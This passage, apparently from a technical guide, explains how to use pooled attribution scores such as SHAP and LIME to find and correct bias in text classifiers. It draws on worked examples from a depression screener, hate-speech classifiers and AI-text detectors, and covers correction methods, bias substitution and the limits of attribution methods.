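L_task is the usual training objective, L_adv is the penalty for revealing the group, and L_rat measures disagreement with the annotators' highlights. The classifier's explanations then matched the highlights more evenly across groups, although stronger penalties reduced its performance somewhat. These results measure fairness by the quality of the explanations rather than by error rates, and a classifier can highlight the right words while still wrongly flagging one group more often.

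A developer can also disable part of a trained model. In *FIND*, an early example, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with small neural networks whose final decision depended on 30 internal features. For each feature, they pooled attribution scores over the training texts and showed crowdworkers the phrases that activated it most. The crowdworkers judged which class the phrases fitted, and the researchers disabled features that the network used for a different class.

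Switching off features worked well on short biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the network had learned to use gender as a clue. Disabling about 11 features reduced the summed gap between genders from 0.25 to 0.16 for false positive rates and from 0.34 to 0.15 for false negative rates. On abusive posts, the crowdworkers' choices made the gender bias worse, because they had kept many features that responded to phrases combining gender with abuse, such as "these girls are terrible". One annotator then disabled every feature involving gender, an average of 18 of the 30. This reduced the bias on the original dataset but lowered the F1 score by 4%. On a second dataset, the gap in false positive rates hardly changed. The method is harder to apply to a larger model such as BERT, which has 768 such features, many of which probably respond to several patterns at once.

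The last option, a separate threshold for each group, leaves the model alone. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients treated for opioid addiction, describes the rule as flagging a case in group a if

s ≥ τ_a

where s is the score and τ_a is that group's threshold. A program picks the thresholds that make the fewest errors while keeping the gaps in error rates within a chosen limit. The operator has to know each person's group at the time of the decision. Where that information is missing, *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) groups similar cases automatically and sets a threshold for each cluster.

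Personal wording is easier to handle, because the text shows whether a post is in the first person. But in an additive screener, raising a post's threshold by the amount its first-person words contribute has the same effect as deleting those words. It would clear the same 45 false positives and lose the same 30 true positives. A smaller increase would clear fewer false positives and lose fewer true positives. No threshold can improve the ranking of posts within a group.

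### When the feature is also the signal

Corrections are most likely to work when the classifier can do its job without the biased feature. Smirnov argues that AI-text detectors often can't. Language models and people who write formally both produce predictable prose, and predictability is the main clue that still works on text from a language model the detector wasn't trained on. One detector flagged 70% of formal student essays at its default threshold.

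None of the six families of correction that Smirnov tested lowered this error without making something else worse. To compare them fairly, Smirnov set the threshold to catch 90% of AI texts. A penalty on the link between predictability and the score raised a RoBERTa detector's false positive rate on student essays from 40% to 98% and ruined its ability to recognise text from unfamiliar language models. Smirnov argues that the penalty weakened the link within each group of writers, while the harm came from the difference between groups. Erasing predictability from another detector's internal features raised the rate by 11 points. Setting the threshold on student essays reduced their false positive rate from 68% to 42%, but the rate for another group could then reach 80%.

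The result applies mainly to detectors that must catch unfamiliar language models in unfamiliar kinds of writing. Within a single domain, the false positive rate was much lower, at 13% to 23%. The only remedy that worked was training on labelled examples of formal human writing, and each new group of writers would need its own examples.

A simple inequality in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) shows why there is a limit:

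false positive rate for a group ≥ share of AI texts caught − distance between the group's writing and AI writing

The distance is 0 if the two kinds of writing are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and the distance is 0.6, it must wrongly flag at least 30% of the group's texts. The same limit applies to a depression screener if some harmless diaries read like posts by people at risk. Only information from outside the text, such as a conversation with the writer, can overcome this limit.

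### Checking that one bias has not replaced another

Wang and Song also tried a correction that needs no training. They added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's excess error on hateful statements about women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and chance could explain both changes. Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the interval for that increase, 1.8 to 6.1 points, excludes zero. In several cases the model's explanation was that immigrants weren't on the list.

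Other models show similar side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four correction methods to ten language models. Each correction targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and they then measured all four biases. Reducing one bias frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment on image classifiers in which removing one known shortcut made the classifier rely more on a second. Reber and colleagues found signs of this in a reward model whose developers had tried to stop it favouring long answers. The model had improved less than simple averages indicated, and may have started to penalise complex answers.

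The overall error rate can hide such a shift. Suppose retraining reduces the screener's false positives from 80 to 50, with 22 among the 360 harmless first-person posts and 28 among the other 440. The rate on first-person posts has fallen from 20% to 6.1%, but the rate on the others has risen from 1.8% to 6.4%, so something else is now pushing impersonal posts over the threshold.

Before making the correction, the analyst should choose which groups and features to check, including some that nobody suspects. The analyst should then test the old and new versions on the same fresh texts, with thresholds that give them equal recall, because a version that flags less will always have fewer false positives. The analyst should also check both false positives and false negatives in every group. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's comparisons, one classifier did better than the other on harmless comments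 about all eight identities but worse on toxic comments about all eight.

These checks cover only the biases on the list. To look for others, the analyst can pool attribution scores over the new version's errors and start again from the highest-ranking words. For the retrained screener, the analyst would begin with the 28 impersonal false positives.

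## When pooled explanations mislead

A pooled score describes the texts that went into it. The total of +64.8 for first-person words describes 80 false positives from the example screener. To conclude from it how the screener works, an analyst has to assume that the words would score similarly in other texts, that a word's score equals its effect on the output, that a low score means little effect, and that everything important about a text can be attributed to individual words. The example screener meets all these conditions because it only adds up weights, but real classifiers can violate any of them.

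### Turning an impression into a rule

People often generalise from far fewer than 80 explanations. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) describe a RoBERTa classifier that judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. From these two scores, a reader might generalise that the classifier relies on strongly positive words and ignores stop words.

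ExSum (short for explanation summary) turns such a conclusion into a rule that a program can check. The rule consists of a condition that picks out certain words and a range that predicts their scores. Three numbers describe its quality:

coverage = share of all words that meet the condition

validity = share of those words whose scores fall in the range

sharpness = 1 − the chance that a random word's score falls in the range

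Under one rule, words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1. The rule covered 1.6% of words and was valid for only 3.1% of those. Lowering the bottom of the range to −0.01 raised the validity to 90%, but a random word's score would fall in that range 71% of the time. Under another rule, stop words score between −0.05 and 0.05, which was valid for 64% of them. Many of the exceptions had positive scores, apparently because masking a stop word makes a sentence ungrammatical and the classifier rates ungrammatical sentences more negatively.

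The rule about "memorable" failed partly because it predicted the size of the scores as well as their direction. Only 0.2% of all words scored as high as "memorable". The direction generalised fairly well, since 92% of a broader group of positive words scored above 0.01, compared with about 60% of all words.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rules that someone might form after reading 1, 10 or 30 explanations. With ten explanations, only one type of rule, about stop words, exceeded 80% validity. They then spent about three hours writing nine rules based on 300 sentences. On 1,910 new sentences, these rules were valid for 89% of words, but random scores would have fallen within the same ranges about 74% of the time.

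Pooling avoids relying on one explanation, but an average can still hide how often a claim is false. Suppose "I" occurs 400 times in a neural network's false positives, with a mean score of +0.3 and 260 positive scores. The claim that "I" pushes these posts toward a flag is then 65% valid. If 60% of all word scores in these posts are positive, which is plausible because the classifier flagged every post, the claim is barely more accurate for "I" than for a random word. Reporting the validity, measured on the confirmation half, next to the mean would reveal this.

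### Credit that two words share

Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the log-odds when a post contains both "give" and "up", and nothing when it contains only one of them. The classifier wrongly flags 50 posts like "I give up, this crossword is impossible". The Shapley value splits the 3 equally between the two words, so each word scores 1.5 in each post and has a pooled total of 75.

The pooled list attributes the errors to both words, which wrongly suggests that each word has its own effect. Deleting "up" from one of these posts lowers the log-odds by 3, twice the word's score, but "up" has no effect in a post that says "I got up early". Adding harmless posts with "up" to the training data might therefore not change how the classifier treats "give up".

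Reading the words in context would quickly solve this case, but it is harder when the two words are far apart. The analyst can then run the classifier on four versions of the post and compute

interaction = f(both words) − f(only "give") − f(only "up") + f(neither)

Here the result is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. It would be zero if each word had a separate effect. Testing every pair among the ten highest-ranked words takes 56 runs per post, while testing every pair in a post of 100 words would take 5,051. Pooled scores are therefore useful for choosing which pairs to test. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) instead uses an attribution method that separates joint effects from the effects of single features when explaining the change from one input to an edited version. Ordinary SHAP merges these effects.

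Pooled lists can also make it look as if nothing caused the errors. In Ghosh's study, for example, three of the four top-ranked words in one model's false positives had negative scores. Suppose that the base value is a probability of 0.30 and that a false positive of 20 words has a probability of 0.80. One word might score +0.88 and the other 19 words −0.02 each:

0.30 + 0.88 − 19 × 0.02 = 0.80

Almost every word in the misclassified post pushed the classifier toward the correct decision, but a single trigger word outweighed them all. If the trigger is "hopeless" in one post, "pills" in another and "goodbye" in a third, each may occur too rarely to stay on the pooled list, while the common words remain with their small negative scores.

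The analyst can notice the gap because the scores are additive. The scores in this post must total +0.50, but the words left on the list total −0.38, so the words missing from the list must total +0.88. Grouping the rare triggers or reading the highest-scoring word in each error may recover this missing contribution. A high base value can also make most scores negative. If the base value is 0.90, the scores in a post with a probability of 0.80 must total −0.10, even though the classifier flags it.

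### A bias that the average score missed

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, found a case where pooled scores missed a large bias. They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets to detect either hate speech or abuse in general, and tested them on HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims. One classifier flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims, such as "I live with two Muslims". But the average LIME score of "Muslims" was −0.002 on the hateful statements it had correctly flagged, so an analyst who relied on that average would have concluded that the word made no difference.

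The researchers argue that a single score mixes up two questions: whether the decision depends on the word, and whether the word is enough to cause the decision. They measure these separately:

necessity = chance that changing the word changes the decision, among similar texts that contain it and get the same decision

sufficiency = chance that putting the word in produces the decision, among similar texts that lack it and get the opposite decision

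In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

The method estimates a word's necessity by replacing random sets of words that include it and recording how often the classifier stops flagging the text. It estimates sufficiency by keeping the word and replacing random sets of the others. A language model writes the replacements, with about 100 altered copies per word. Balkır and colleagues trained this model only on harmless posts, because a model trained on all posts might write something hateful next to "Muslims", and the method would then attribute the resulting flag to that word instead of the new text.

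Removing any one of "I", "my" or "can't sleep" from the post "I can't sleep and my exams are next week" clears it, so each has a necessity of 1. None of them could trigger a flag alone, so each has a sufficiency of 0 when it is the only one left and the replacement words have no weight. "Hopeless", with a weight of +2.0, would bring a post to the threshold by itself.

The table gives the results for "Muslims". The scores are averages over hateful statements that each classifier correctly flagged, while the flag rates come from neutral and positive statements.

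| Dataset and labels | Harmless statements flagged | LIME | SHAP | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 78% | 0.013 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Founta, abuse | 78% | 0.042 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Davidson, hate | 78% | −0.002 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Davidson, abuse | 22% | −0.032 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Vidgen, hate | 82% | 0.042 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 96% | 0.087 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

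Sufficiency identified the one classifier that usually let harmless mentions pass. SHAP gave that classifier almost the same score as the Founta abuse classifier, which flagged more than three times as many harmless statements. Necessity revealed that the Founta abuse classifier had a different fault: it had learned to react to insults whatever their target. It had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged 37% of insults aimed at objects, such as a statement about hating cauliflower.

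LIME's failure may have more to do with this experiment than with the method itself. Like SHAP, LIME removes words and reruns the classifier, so it should have detected a word that SHAP scored at 0.89. All of LIME's averages are close to zero, possibly because of a problem with the default settings or the code. The averages still put the six classifiers in roughly the right order for Muslims, but an analyst auditing only one classifier would have had nothing to compare an average of −0.002 with.

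Balkır and colleagues also pooled scores over correct decisions. Pooling over the false positives might have revealed the bias, because a harmless sentence about Muslims contains few other words that could trigger a flag. Attribution scores identified biased predictions in the identity-swap tests by Wang and colleagues, though they weren't reliable for choosing the fairest model. A low average score is a poor reason to rule out a word the analyst already suspects, particularly when replacing it in a few hundred texts would show whether the suspicion is correct.

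### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model reacts to a change. The theorem covers methods that have the additive property and are linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

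Two hypothetical AI-text detectors use only the number of paragraphs. Both give a probability of 0.9 to a text with one paragraph and 0.4 to a text with ten. Between those points, the first detector's output falls steadily, while the second's drops to 0.2 at five paragraphs and then rises. If the base value is one paragraph, the score for a ten-paragraph text must be 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 for both detectors. But adding an eleventh paragraph would probably lower the first detector's output and raise the second's.

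The theorem extends this idea to any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose that someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model reacts to a small change in a feature. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly detecting a reaction, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches 1. The proof requires features that can take many values, a base value outside the range of changes under study, and a set of possible models flexible enough to vary freely between the base value and that range. Neural networks are flexible enough, but the scores are reliable if the analyst knows that the model is linear.

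Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how often the scores mislead in practice, which a worst-case result doesn't establish. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and used the scores to predict the effects of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

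The experiments didn't include text, and the theorem doesn't transfer neatly to words. If a word can only be present or blank, blank is the base value, and the word doesn't interact with other words, its score is exactly the effect of blanking it out. But the score of "I" against a blank doesn't measure the effect of replacing "I" with "she". The theorem applies more directly to numerical features such as paragraph count and length.

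Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes of interest instead. This can take many runs when a feature has many possible values; one of their examples, with ten features, needs about 20,000. Testing a single rewrite takes only two runs per text, but an analyst can't test every rewrite. Pooled scores can help the analyst choose which ones to try, and testing a wrong choice wastes only a few hundred runs.

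*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can always be faithful to the model, stable from one trained model to another, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If "exams" and "revision" nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a screener that relies on the first word, and the next may produce one that relies on the second. The two screeners can be equally accurate, but a faithful ranking has to differ between them. The paper proposes averaging the scores over several trained models. That suits a claim about the training data, but someone investigating one deployed classifier needs to know which words that classifier relies on.

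### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A pooled list helps only if its reader notices something suspicious in it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on one of these shortcuts if adding the shortcut to other images produced the answer linked to it more than 85% of the time.

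The attribution methods highlighted the tag and the stripes fairly well in images that contained them. On images without the shortcut, they didn't clearly show that the classifier relied on it, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when explaining classifiers that ignored it. An analyst could therefore miss a real shortcut and report one that the classifier doesn't use.

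The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a classifier. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Even among people who knew which shortcuts to look for, the median fell to 2 only with a method that tests for concepts named in advance.

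Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained a program to tell whether an explanation came from a classifier with a shortcut or a clean one. Using attribution heatmaps for simple pictures of shapes, the program was right 72–83% of the time on classifiers it had not encountered before, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it had learned from labelled explanations of classifiers with the same shortcut, which nobody has when the shortcut is unknown.

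Pooling over errors avoids the hardest part of the test by Adebayo and colleagues, because a word that causes false positives must occur in them, so the analyst is looking at the right texts. Words are also easier to name than a slight blur. Clustering explanations has revealed unexpected shortcuts before, such as padding around aeroplane pictures that researchers had missed by eye.

A pooled list can miss a shortcut if legitimate cues rank above it. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their association with toxic comments, the top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups in the dataset. Their own method, which looks for broader patterns, found terms for six of the eight. Although they ranked associations in the data rather than attribution scores, a pooled list of explanations could have the same problem. Comparing the false positives with matched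 true positives helps to separate shortcuts from legitimate cues.

### What the scores leave out

A missing word may cause a false negative. The example screener misses "Can't sleep again" because the post has no pronoun, but the explanation's only word score is +1.6 for "can't sleep", so it doesn't show the cause of the error. If the base value comes from the average text, a missing "I" can receive a negative score, but only if the classifier has a separate input for every word in its vocabulary. A language model receives only the tokens in the text, so the method can't score a missing one. The analyst can instead look for words that score highly in true positives and seldom occur in the false negatives, then add them to the false negatives to see whether the decision changes.

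Length, layout and word order aren't properties of any particular word either. Suppose a detector adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every text with more than 300 words. In a 400-word text, the Shapley values divide this equally, giving each word about 0.004. If "the" occurs 25 times, its occurrences total 0.09 and it may top the pooled list, although replacing it with another word wouldn't change the score. An analyst who finds only common words at the top should measure length and layout directly.

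The true-or-false expressions that Ravuru and Srivastava used can capture such features, for example by checking whether a text has more than a certain number of list items. In one part of a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved length and formatting rather than particular words. Topic and style are harder to express this way, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't find biases based on them.

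The errors may also lack combinations of words that occur in new data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that a feature can score zero on every text in a dataset even though the model uses it. A simple example shows how scores can cancel. Suppose that half of all posts contain both "mental" and "health", the other half contain neither, and a classifier gives these outputs:

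| | Without "health" | With "health" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "mental" | 0 | 1.5 |
| With "mental" | 0.5 | 1 |

Computing SHAP values against the average post requires evaluating posts that contain only one of the two words, and no such posts occur in the data. For a post with both words, adding "mental" first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75, while adding it after "health" lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so "mental" scores zero. The same happens in posts with neither word. If new users start writing "mental" without "health", the word will raise the output of their posts by 0.5.

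The paper's remedy is to shuffle each feature's values separately across the texts before computing and pooling the scores. In this example, shuffling produces posts with only one of the words, and the mean absolute score of "mental" rises from 0 to 0.125. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature with a small pooled score after shuffling has little effect on the predictions, even when Kernel SHAP only approximates the Shapley values. The method suits classifiers that use word counts or measurements. Shuffling the words of whole posts would give a language model nonsense, so collecting new texts and pooling the scores again makes more sense for such models.

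### Readers who expect a pattern

Someone who already believes a screener is biased against personal writing will probably notice "I" and "my" on a list and overlook "next" and "week". Zhou and colleagues tested rules that combined a few explanations with a reasonable prior belief, such as that more positive words have higher scores. These rules had low validity overall because the beliefs were often wrong.

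Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to p-values, which scientists often misread even though their meaning is precise. They argue that attribution scores are worse, because the methods are all said to measure importance but produce different scores, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. A survey by Sarpong and Commey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bordt and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question. For example, "Would this post pass without its pronouns?" has a clear answer, unlike "Are pronouns important?", which could mean several things.

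A blind comparison can reduce the influence of expectations. The analyst gives colleagues two unlabelled lists of words, one from the false positives and one from matched true positives, and asks which contains the suspected bias. If they can't pick the right list more often than chance, the analyst may have mostly imagined the pattern. They should see several pairs drawn from different samples of texts, since one correct guess could easily be luck.

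A developer can also build a biased classifier whose explanations look harmless. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proved that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations may need an impractical number of them to check whether the two match. An auditor who can submit texts to the classifier can do better by ignoring the supplied explanations and comparing its decisions on original and edited posts.
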